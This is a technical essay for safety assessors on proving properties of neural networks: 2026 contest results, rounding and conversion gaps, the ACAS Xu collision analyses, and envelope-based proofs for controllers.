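One benchmark from the 2026 contest shows how much the number of proofs can depend on the tool. It uses small networks that sort sentences sent to a chatbot, and the property to prove is that a network correctly classifies every point in a region around a sentence and its rewordings. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without splitting. It found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 checks, but proved the property in only 161 of the other 418. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found the same number of counterexamples and proved all 418. An assessor who saw only SuperSimple's results would have 257 undecided checks that a better tool could have settled.

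### What tools can verify in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 contest, whose main track contained 3,373 checks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, on a rented computer with one graphics processor. It proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on six benchmarks show how much the difficulty varies:

| Networks | Parameters | Checks | Proved | Counter­examples | Not solved |
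|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Chatbot sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, large network (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

ACAS Xu checks that once took hours or days are now routine. Three tools solved all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds each, and PyRAT took less than three seconds for each of the first 36.

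A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every check on a network with 138 million parameters, but not every check on transformers less than a thousandth of that size. Transformers, the design behind chatbots, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The checks also differ, since some on the large network change only a single pixel, whereas the transformer benchmark excludes every check that a simple method could solve. For traffic signs, the tool proved nothing but found violations in four-fifths of the checks, so most of the proofs are missing because the networks violate the property being checked.

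Verifying the perception network of a real car is still a much larger task. The contest includes an object detector based on the well-known YOLO design, but this version replaces the main part with a much smaller network and uses images of 52 by 52 pixels. The image in the braking example has more than 200 times as many pixels.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list four such networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of them labels 84 per cent of test images correctly, and the verification tool α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct for 66 per cent when each colour value can change by up to 2/255 of its range. Another, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labels 57 per cent correctly, and the tool proved the correct label for 35 per cent. A supplier who calls a network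 "verified robust" should be able to give both its accuracy and the percentage of test images for which the correct label was proved.

The tools make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. There may be more wrong answers, because the organisers usually don't know the correct one. If a tool wrongly reports a property as proved, nobody notices unless another tool finds a counterexample.

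In the contest, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, 77 more than the tool α,β-CROWN. Those results may be right, but the benchmark's designers had excluded most checks with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal tools that report proofs of false claims. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the contest.

An assessor can hardly review the code of a verifier. The developers of Vibecheck, which came second in the contest with no wrong answers, created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Proof certificates offer an alternative to reviewing the code, because they record the verifier's reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it. Cordeiro and colleagues report that the verifier Marabou can produce certificates and that researchers have built a checker for them that uses exact arithmetic, which is slower than the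 usual kind. The contest's organisers hope to require certificates eventually.

### From the verified file to the running software

Most verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, and the computer rounds any result that falls between two of them.

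This can break a proved property even in the small network above. In exact arithmetic, y is greater than 0 whenever x₂ is greater than 0. But with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.000000001, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to 1, so the running program returns y = 0 and violates the property even though the proof is correct.

Researchers have known for years that a safety guarantee proved in exact arithmetic can fail when the network's computations are rounded. As Cordeiro and colleagues recount, Jia and Rinard devised an algorithm that searches for inputs where this happens, and used it to invalidate guarantees that verifiers had produced. Zombori and colleagues constructed networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding.

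The result also depends on the order of operations. A computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers that calculates 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gets 0, because it rounds the first sum back to 100,000,000. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Verifiers usually read the network from a file in the ONNX format, which doesn't fix this order. Compilers and graphics processors order the operations to run faster, and the order can differ between machines. A supplier therefore can't assume that a tool that accounts for rounding on one machine also does so for another. PyRAT's developers, for example, claim that their tool handles rounding soundly on ordinary processors, but don't claim this for graphics processors.

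The direct solution is to verify the program that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this by extracting the network's implementation as plain C code and applying general software verifiers, which can reason about the exact rounding. The paper also expands NeuroCodeBench, a collection of test problems for such tools. It concludes that the approach is feasible in principle, but that existing tools cannot yet handle the scale of the problem. Most of the leading software verifiers already give far fewer wrong verdicts as a result of the collection.

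In the meantime, a supplier can prove a property with a margin large enough to absorb rounding errors. Suppose a tool proves that the score for "clear of conflict" is always at least 0.01 above the lowest score. If every score in the deployed network is within 0.001 of the verified network's score, rounding cannot make "clear of conflict" the lowest. Engineers can measure the differences on millions of inputs, but only an analysis of the rounding would guarantee that they never exceed 0.001.

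Rounding errors this small probably matter most where a property holds with no margin or where an attacker chooses the inputs. Other steps can change the network's behaviour much more. Developers often convert a network's numbers to 8-bit integers to save memory and power, and a proof about the original doesn't automatically apply to the converted version. Tools can verify converted networks, but only with different methods. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, converting a network to ONNX is also largely manual, and nobody verifies the conversion.

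Before an image reaches the network, other software resizes it and adjusts its colours. Luo and Liu define this preprocessing as a separate step and leave it out unless it is critical. That simplifies a research paper but leaves a gap in a safety case. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found a 6 per cent difference in accuracy when researchers considered the whole process, including camera noise and image processing. They also cite a difference of 2.9 per cent between repetitions of the same training run on different platforms. A proof therefore applies only to one particular trained network, and a supplier who retrains it must repeat the proof.

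### Linking the proof to the surrounding program

The network receives numbers, but the program around it deals with temperatures, distances and commands. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting the two the embedding gap. They write e for the conversion of real quantities into the network's inputs, f for the network, u for the conversion of its outputs into answers, and s for the surrounding program. A proof about the program then needs three steps:

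1. The network f has the network property.
2. If f has this property, then e, f and u together give the right answers about real quantities.
3. If they give the right answers, the program s meets its own specification.

A component proof supplies only the first step. Suppose the thermostat's network expects a number between 0 and 1 representing a temperature between −20 and 40 degrees Celsius, so that e(T) = (T + 20)/60. A tool has proved that the network outputs at least 0.5 for every input from 0 to 0.417, and u turns any such output into the command "boiler on". Since e(5) is just under 0.417, every reading from −20 to 5 degrees produces that command, which establishes the second step. For the third step, someone has to show that the program passes on the latest reading and sends the command to the boiler.

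Now someone replaces the sensor with one that reports in Fahrenheit. At −5 degrees Celsius it sends 23, which e converts to 0.717. That value is outside the proved range, so the boiler may stay off while the house freezes.

The gap can also cause false alarms. If an input uses 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes", a verifier may treat every number in between as possible and return a counterexample at 0.97, which has no meaning in the program. Cordeiro and colleagues know of only one language, Vehicle, that helps engineers translate between the two levels automatically. All three steps concern software, so even a complete proof of this kind does not cover the boiler or the pipes.

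### Questions for the supplier

An assessor who receives a component proof can ask the supplier:

1. What does the property state in plain words, who compared those words with the file, and which step of the safety argument needs it?
2. Which operating conditions does the input set cover, and how many attempts in each condition ended in a proof, a counterexample or "unknown"?
3. What did you do about the counterexamples?
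4. Which tool and version did you use, and has a second tool or a certificate checker confirmed the result?
5. Is the verified file the one that runs in the vehicle, after all conversion and compilation? If not, how far can the outputs differ, and how much slack does the proof have?
6. Who checked the units, scaling and preprocessing on both sides of the network?
7. Which changes to the network, the compiler or the hardware would make you repeat the proof?

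Answering the first question first can save the most work, because if no step of the safety argument depends on the property, the answers to the other questions hardly matter.

### What a proof gives that sampling cannot

If an engineer runs a network on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs and finds no failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs from the same source would fail. ACAS Xu gives an advisory every second, so even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a wrong output about every three hours of use. The engineer would need three billion samples without a failure to lower the limit to one in a billion, and the result would still not apply to inputs from a different source.

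A directed search finds failures much faster than random sampling, but it can miss them too. One benchmark in the 2026 contest contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, while SuperSimple, whose search had done so well on the chatbot sentences, found none. The hidden counterexamples are artificial, so they don't indicate how often searches miss failures in real networks, but an assessor who has only search results can't rule out a missed failure.

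A sound proof rules out failure on every input in X, including rare inputs and inputs chosen by an attacker. Engineers can therefore also use the result as a step in a larger proof. The argument for the braking car needed the network to report a stationary vehicle every time before the car is within 40 metres of it. A proof can establish this for the images in X, whereas with a test result, that step and everything that depends on it would become statements about probability.

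## Checking the closed loop: what happened with ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a good test of how much component proofs contribute to system safety, because two groups checked the same 45 networks with and without the rest of the system. Katz and colleagues examined the networks alone in 2017, and in 2022 Bak and Tran checked them in a closed loop with two moving aircraft, looking for collisions.

### The ten network properties

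In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties describing sensible advice. They wanted to show that the networks do not order unnecessary turns, give consistent advice within each region, and do not advise strong turns when the loss of vertical separation is still far off.

| Property | Networks checked | Held | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder far away and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
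| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
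| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Intruder far away, on a different network from property 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 ended in a counterexample, and 5 ran out of time. People sometimes cite this work as if the networks had passed every check.

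The violations had different causes. For property 8, the tool found an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of this, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix it. The 35 violations of property 2 came from a flaw in the property, which didn't allow for the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. The team considered this behavior acceptable.

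Most of the properties cover only a small set of inputs. Property 3, the near-head-on case discussed earlier, covers 300 feet of a distance range of more than 60,000, and similarly narrow ranges of angle and speed. Multiplying the fractions for the five inputs gives about one 40-millionth of the networks' input range. Volume is a fairer measure here than for images, because two aircraft can meet in almost any state in that range. Only Property 7 covers every distance, angle and speed in the range, and the tool never proved or disproved it.

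Property 5 is odd because it covers situations where the aircraft are already in a near mid-air collision, by Bak and Tran's definition. It applies to distances of 250 to 400 feet, on the network that the system uses when there is no vertical separation left.

Property 4 is more useful. The ownship is catching up with the intruder at 200 to 500 feet per second, so it has roughly 3 to 9 seconds before reaching it. At the lower closing speeds, a sustained turn keeps the aircraft apart. But the proof covers only a single advisory, so it doesn't show what the networks advise one second later.

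### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran analysed the loop without reasoning about neurons. They modified the system to round the state of the two aircraft before it runs a network. In their first attempt, they rounded positions in steps of 500 feet, speeds in steps of 100 feet per second and headings in steps of 1.5 degrees. The rounded system has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one that matters.

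The method then works backwards:

1. List all the collisions. Bak and Tran divided them into 1,267,200 cells, according to the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading, the last advisory, and whether the aircraft were flying level or losing vertical separation.
2. Go back one second. The last advisory fixes how fast the ownship was turning, so the equations of motion give the exact set of states from which the aircraft could have reached that cell.
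3. Run the networks on every rounded state in this set, once for each advisory that could have come before. Keep only the states in which the network really gives the advisory assumed in step 2.
4. Go back another second from the states that remain, and repeat. If none remain, no encounter ends in that cell. If the aircraft are now more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range, the chain is a complete encounter that ends in a collision.
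5. Replay that encounter without rounding. If the original system collides too, the counterexample is real. If it does not, halve one of the rounding steps and start again.

Bak and Tran prove that this procedure eventually produces either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one. A safety proof for the rounded system does not prove that the original is safe, because the original may behave differently between the rounded points.

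The analysis makes assumptions that favour the system. It assumes that the sensors are perfect and that the ownship obeys every advisory immediately and exactly. It also assumes that both aircraft keep a constant speed and that the intruder never turns. Collisions are checked for only once a second.

A noisy sensor or a slow pilot can't be the cause of a collision found under these assumptions. But the same assumptions weaken a safety proof. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the whole 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran say that existing techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

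### The collisions they found

On a rented server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred in the original system.

The most worrying case is a tail chase. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second, and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100. The ownship has already cleared the intruder's path. The starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart if the ownship had kept straight on. Seven seconds into the encounter, the system advises a weak right turn and repeats it 47 times in a row, which takes the ownship back into the intruder's path. After 61 seconds the aircraft are 254 feet apart. This may be the same tendency to repeat an advisory that Katz and colleagues had accepted for distant intruders, but the trace alone isn't enough to establish the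 cause.

In another encounter, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. The fault seems to lie in the system's design as much as in the networks.

A third encounter lasts 159 seconds and involves a slow intruder, flying at 390 feet per second. Near the end, the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and its relative angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although both values describe the same direction. The advisory switches at that moment from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the collision. An engineer could write a network property requiring the same advisory on both sides of the jump, which none of the original ten properties did.

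### The speeds with a safety proof

Most of these collisions involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran tried again with only fast ones, flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding as well, they proved the rounded system safe at those speeds. The proof took about 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases.

They could not extend it to 950 feet per second. At 964 feet per second, the original system has a near mid-air collision when the aircraft are also losing vertical separation. The aircraft are 498.5 feet apart, just under the 500-foot limit. This still violates the requirement, but an assessor would worry less about it than about the tail chase.

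The proof is of limited practical use because it covers speeds from about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, around the speed of sound, and most unmanned aircraft are much slower. A developer relying on the proof would also have to install the rounding in the aircraft. Bak and Tran expect this to degrade the controller's performance only slightly in most cases.

### Would random simulation have found the same collisions?

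Earlier researchers had evaluated the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran batches of that size under their own assumptions, drawing starting states at random from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches for level flight and 100 with the vertical separation shrinking.

In level flight, each batch averaged 17.07 collisions, or about one per 88,000 runs. Sampling would therefore have found a collision almost at once.

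With shrinking vertical separation, the average was 0.07 per batch, which is seven collisions in 150 million runs. If collisions occur independently at this rate, the probability that a batch contains none is

e^(−0.07) ≈ 0.93.

An engineer who ran one such batch would have about a 93 per cent chance of seeing no collision. They could correctly conclude that collisions are rare under these conditions, but not that they are impossible.

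Random runs also gave a misleading picture of which encounters are dangerous. In the level-flight collisions, the ownship averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two figures.) No collision in 150 million level-flight runs involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second or an ownship faster than 452. The backward analysis found level-flight collisions with an intruder at 390 and with an ownship at 882. Someone who relied on the random runs might have wrongly declared the system safe for any ownship above 500 feet per second.

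This was a comparison with blind sampling, and a falsification tool might have done much better.

### What this means for the network proofs

Properties 3 and 4 held on all 42 networks checked but did not prevent these collisions. They do not apply to the encounters described above, because the ownship is slower than 980 feet per second in every one. The proofs are correct, but the properties came from an intuition about what good advice looks like, and nobody had shown that such advice would keep the aircraft apart in the situations the properties cover.

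Formal methods worked rather well here once they were applied to the closed loop. The backward analysis covered every combination of speeds in the operating range and found collisions that 150 million random runs had missed.

One objection is that these were early prototypes, as the title of Bak and Tran's paper says. Other research also uses substitutes for the finished system. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, because parts of the ACAS X family were unfinished and not public. They call these systems "notional examples", and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes them as proof-of-concept implementations inspired by early prototypes.

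The reply is right about aircraft, since the collisions are no evidence that the certified lookup tables fail in the same way. Bak and Tran's analysis does not show whether the table behind these networks would have avoided the collisions. But the reply is no defense of the network proofs, because the prototypes that collided are the same networks for which Katz and colleagues had proved the properties.

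A better defense of component proofs is that the properties were badly chosen. Julian and Kochenderfer mention work that derived network properties from the aircraft's motion, so that a network with those properties keeps the closed loop safe.

Whether the networks are unsafe also depends on how "unsafe" is defined. Collision avoidance systems are usually approved for reducing collisions across many simulated encounters, and by that measure the networks did about as well as the table. Bak and Tran object that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the tail chase. An average does not reveal such cases, but a single counterexample does not show how often they occur, so an assessor probably needs both kinds of evidence.

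### Other closed-loop analyses

Most closed-loop tools use reachability analysis, which works forwards in time. They start with a box of possible states and calculate a larger box that contains every state the system can reach by the next control step. They then bound the network's output over that box and repeat the process. If no box touches the collision zone, no encounter from the starting box ends in a collision.

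In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Arthur Clavière and three colleagues analysed the ACAS Xu networks in a closed loop. They fixed the ownship's speed at 700 feet per second and the intruder's at 600, put both aircraft at the same altitude, and started each encounter when the intruder came within 8,000 feet. Unlike Bak and Tran, they covered every instant between control steps and used the original networks without rounding. After about 12 days of computation, they had proved safety for 90.3 per cent of the starting states.

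The other 9.7 per cent are undecided. They may still be safe, because each box also contains states that no aircraft can reach, and the proof fails if one of those touches the collision zone. Undecided states were most common when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right, where the proofs covered only about 75 per cent of states. Clavière and colleagues suggest using the results in a runtime monitor that switches to a more robust controller whenever an encounter starts in an undecided state.

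The computing times of different methods are hard to compare. According to Bak and Tran, Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of HorizontalCAS took 227 hours of processor time for a single pair of speeds. Their own analysis took 61 seconds for the same speeds and larger networks. But Julian and Kochenderfer's method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, none of which Bak and Tran considered.

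### What closed-loop tools can do in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of verification tools, shows their progress. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) tried four tools on 12 systems controlled by neural networks. All four proved that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the vehicle ahead starts to brake, and none needed more than four seconds of computation. The network controlling the car receives measured speeds and distances, not camera images.

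The aircraft example uses VerticalCAS rather than the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The intruder starts about 130 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it at one of four speeds. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for ten seconds. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, the system meets this requirement at the two lower speeds and violates it at the two higher ones.

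Those violations are less alarming than they look. At the two higher speeds, an ownship that starts 129 feet above the intruder cannot stay more than 100 feet away even with the strongest climb the model permits, so no network could have met the requirement. The aircraft are also at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally. An assessor who saw only "falsified" in a results table could easily blame the network.

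Small differences in the model can change the result of verification. Three of the tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range when the network acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, models the network as acting continuously, and the same controller fails under that assumption.

Progress has slowed on these examples. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had used the same 12 systems, and Sasaki and colleagues report essentially unchanged outcomes for the returning tools, although one became much faster. Every network in the comparison has at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. A spacecraft docking problem with a simple controller remains unsolved. For a drone, one tool could prove the requirement only when the range of starting values was 100 times smaller in each direction.

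Much of the difficulty comes from overestimates that compound with each step. If each step makes the box 10 per cent wider than necessary, it is 1.6 times too wide after 5 steps and 117 times too wide after 50. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) points out that a controller that acts more often usually controls better, but the tools can prove less about it because it needs more steps to cover the same period. The paper proposes replacing the network with simple linear formulas plus an error allowance, which makes it possible to analyse a controller that acts continuously.

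They tried this on a taxiing aircraft guided by a camera, using generated images as in the taxiway benchmark described above. Earlier researchers had reduced each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels to make the problem small enough.

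## Deriving the network property from the system's own safety proof

The guarantees of closed-loop tools often cover only a few seconds because overestimates grow with each control step. This is of limited use for a car that may follow other traffic for hours. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) avoids this problem by first proving from the physics, without any network, which control actions keep the system safe for an unlimited time. A verification tool then checks that the network outputs only such actions.

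That check is a component proof, like those for the ACAS Xu networks. Katz and colleagues based their properties on a description of good advice, whereas this property is derived from the system requirement. Proving it therefore also establishes the requirement, under assumptions that an assessor can list. I know of no better argument for component proofs in the literature on control networks.

### When may the car accelerate?

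Teuber and colleagues use the running example of a car with adaptive cruise control that approaches a vehicle driving ahead at constant speed. The system requirement is that the gap between them stays above zero. The network receives the gap and the relative speed and outputs an acceleration. The version below simplifies the paper's constraints and uses different numbers.

The car is closing on the vehicle ahead at 10 metres per second. Full braking reduces the closing speed by 5 metres per second every second. The network makes a decision every half second, and it has just proposed to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. Nothing can correct that decision for half a second, so it is safe only if the car could accelerate for that long, then brake fully, and still not touch the vehicle ahead. The calculation has three parts:

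- At the present closing speed, the gap shrinks by 10 × 0.5 = 5 metres before the next decision.
- The acceleration takes away another ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 metres.
- The closing speed is then 11 metres per second, and full braking from there uses up 11² / (2 × 5) = 12.1 metres.

Accelerating is therefore safe only if the gap exceeds 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 metres. The same calculation gives limits for other actions at this closing speed:

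| Gap | What the car may do |
|---|---|
| 10 m or less | Even full braking is too late |
| 10 to 15 m | Brake, and hard enough: at 12 m, by at least about 2.9 m/s² |
| 15 to 17.35 m | Hold its speed, but not accelerate at 2 m/s² |
| More than 17.35 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² |

For a gap g, a closing speed c and an acceleration a, which is negative when the car brakes, the general condition is

g > 0.5c + 0.125a + (c + 0.5a)²/10

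as long as the car is still closing at the end of the half second. The network property is that the output a satisfies this condition for every g and c from which full braking would still avoid contact. At 10 metres per second, it forbids an output of 2 at every gap from 10 to 17.35 metres.

The paper's conditions are longer. They count a closing speed as negative and treat zero acceleration as a separate case. They also cover a car that stops closing the gap partway through a control period, so that the gap is smallest at that moment and not at the end of the period.

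### From single actions to an unlimited time

The method has four steps.

A control envelope is a set of permitted control actions for each state. The car's envelope always permits full braking, and permits any other acceleration that meets the condition above. Teuber and colleagues write the envelope and the equations of motion in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion. They use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the envelope is safe, meaning that the gap never reaches zero, however often the control loop repeats.

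The proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every permitted action keeps true. For the car, the invariant is that full braking would still avoid contact. Suppose the gap is 18 metres and the car accelerates, as the envelope permits. Half a second later the gap is 12.75 metres and the closing speed is 11 metres per second, so full braking needs 12.1 metres and the invariant still holds. The envelope now requires braking of at least about 4.4 metres per second squared. Since every permitted action preserves the invariant, the argument works for any number of steps.

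A method called ModelPlex automatically turns the envelope into a condition on single actions. The condition is a formula that takes the current state and a proposed action, and is true only if the envelope permits the action.

The component proof must show that the network obeys the condition in every state of the invariant. It does not need to cover states outside the invariant, such as a gap of 3 metres at a closing speed of 10, because a car that obeys the envelope never reaches them. The set of acceptable outputs depends on the input, since more actions are allowed at a gap of 30 metres than at 12.

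The envelope permits every action the network can choose, so the proof that the envelope is safe also applies to the closed loop with the network. To make this rigorous, Teuber and colleagues define a program in differential dynamic logic with exactly the same inputs and outputs as the network, and prove that the loop formed by this program and the plant is safe. Nobody has to reason about hundreds of neurons in the theorem prover, because the network verifier has already checked the network's outputs against the envelope.

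The result is a single proof about a program, a network and a physical system. The Vehicle language also connects network verifiers to a theorem prover. But according to Teuber and colleagues, it accepts only linear properties in a standard form, and the braking equations are nonlinear.

A developer who retrains the network can keep the envelope and its proof, and repeats only the check on the network.

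### Conditions with curves in them

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, which are sums of quantities multiplied by constants. The car's condition contains a squared term, so Teuber and colleagues built a tool, N³V, that breaks nonlinear conditions into queries an ordinary verifier can handle.

The tool starts by replacing each curve with straight lines that are known to be either always too high or always too low. Suppose it has to show that the gap exceeds c²/10 for every closing speed c between 0 and 10. It can instead show that the gap exceeds c, because c is never smaller than c²/10 in that range. But the straight line is too strict in the middle of the range. At a closing speed of 5, it requires a gap of 5 metres when the curve requires only 2.5, so a gap of 4 metres looks like a violation when it isn't one.

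The conditions also have many parts joined by "and" and "or". The tool divides the input space into pieces that don't overlap and gives the verifier one query for each piece, so the verifier never analyses the same region twice. For one of the aircraft networks described below, N³V needed about 19,000 queries, while expanding the conditions in the obvious way could have produced up to 39 trillion combinations.

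Finally, the tool has to discard the false violations. A ReLU network behaves like a linear formula in the region around an input where the same neurons stay switched on. When the verifier returns a possible violation, N³V replaces the network with that formula and uses an exact solver to search the whole region for a point that violates the original curved condition. The solver's problem then involves a few input variables instead of hundreds of neurons.

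The method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, and it can list every region where the network breaks the rule. Without the exact check, one of the two aircraft networks that passed would have failed on the straight-line approximation.

### Three case studies

For the cruise control, Teuber and colleagues trained two networks in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error. The larger one, with four layers of 64 neurons, chose unsafe actions in about 3 per cent of its input range, and some of these led to simulated crashes. They trained it further, starting about 13 per cent of the runs inside the unsafe regions. After two rounds, N³V took about two minutes to prove the network safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 on a scale that runs to 100.

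They also tried four closed-loop tools on this problem. One of them, NNV, took 711 seconds to prove that 0.009 per cent of the states stay safe for a tenth of a second, and the other three reached no result. However, the problem favoured their own method, and closed-loop tools did much better on the car-following problem in the ARCH-COMP comparison. The cruise control model is also unrealistic, since it allows braking of 100 units. If those are metres per second squared, that is about ten times what a good car can do.

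In the second study, a neural network had to steer a Zeppelin around obstacles in turbulent wind. The trained network flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, so the researchers expected it to be safe or nearly so. N³V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Training and testing had both drawn the turbulence uniformly at random, which hardly ever produces the sequences of gusts that cause trouble, so an assessor with only the flight record would have had no warning of the problem.

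The third study used networks for vertical collision avoidance, which advise a pilot to climb or descend. Each has 270 neurons. Teuber and colleagues didn't have to invent an envelope, because earlier researchers had already proved one safe for ACAS X. They checked all relative altitudes up to 8,000 feet, with 6 to 40 seconds left before the aircraft meet and an intruder in level flight. There is one network for each previous advisory:

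| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
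| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network tells the pilot to climb and then to descend. Six seconds later there is a near mid-air collision that different advice would have avoided.

The two "safe" results hold only for an intruder that does not climb or descend. When it could, a partial search found violations for these two networks as well. The analysis also leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict", as the earlier work on the envelope had done. "Safe" therefore means only that the network's instructions never cause a collision, and a network that always answered "clear of conflict" would pass even though it never gave an instruction when one was needed.

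The counts of unsafe regions need similar care, because they don't measure how large the regions are or how often an aircraft enters them. A violation may be harmless if the envelope is stricter than necessary. In the simplified car example, however, every violation is harmful, because a car that accelerates 16 metres behind another vehicle will hit it whatever it does next.

Even so, an assessor learns much more from these failed proofs than from a failed robustness check. Each one identifies a state in which the network chooses an action outside the only set that anyone has proved safe. Teuber and colleagues remark that a shortage of networks that are safe for an unlimited time is holding up further case studies.

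### Finding an envelope

To use the method, someone has to find an envelope and an invariant. In their 2025 review *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes replace a requirement on the closed loop with a condition on single steps. Feedback, delayed consequences or instability can make this impossible.

The car example shows how an invariant handles delayed consequences. Accelerating at 16 metres does no harm during the next half second, but the car crashes about two seconds later. The limit of 17.35 metres accounts for this because it includes the braking that has to follow.

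Control engineers have worked out such limits for cars and aircraft over many years. For a less familiar plant, a developer can search for a barrier certificate, a formula that gives each state a number, together with a proof that the number never crosses from the safe side of zero to the unsafe side. Some researchers train a second network to find one. Fink and colleagues find this attractive for jobs such as temperature regulation, but they describe constructing valid certificates for large networks as an open research problem. This method therefore takes far less work when the plant is well studied.

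The networks also have to be fairly small, because the proof has to cover the entire operating range. The largest that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs and a few measured inputs. Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the input set is a small box around one image.

### What the guarantee still assumes

"Safe for an unlimited time" is a statement about a model. Suppose the gap is 18 metres, the sensors report a closing speed of 10 metres per second, and the network accelerates as the envelope permits. A small error in any one assumption is enough for a crash:

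| Assumption | What is really the case | Gap needed to accelerate safely |
|---|---|---|
| The network receives the true state | The closing speed is 11 m/s | 20.2 m |
| The model of the plant is right | The road is wet, and full braking gives 4 m/s² | 20.4 m |
| The controller keeps to its period | One step takes 0.7 s instead of 0.5 s | 20.5 m |

The plant model includes the other driver's behavior. In the paper's example, the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, but many rear-end collisions begin with the vehicle ahead braking. If it brakes as hard as the car behind, the closing speed doesn't fall until the vehicle ahead has stopped. An assessor should ask for an envelope that allows for such braking.

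The software must also compute what the verifier analysed, with the reservations about rounding and conversion described earlier.

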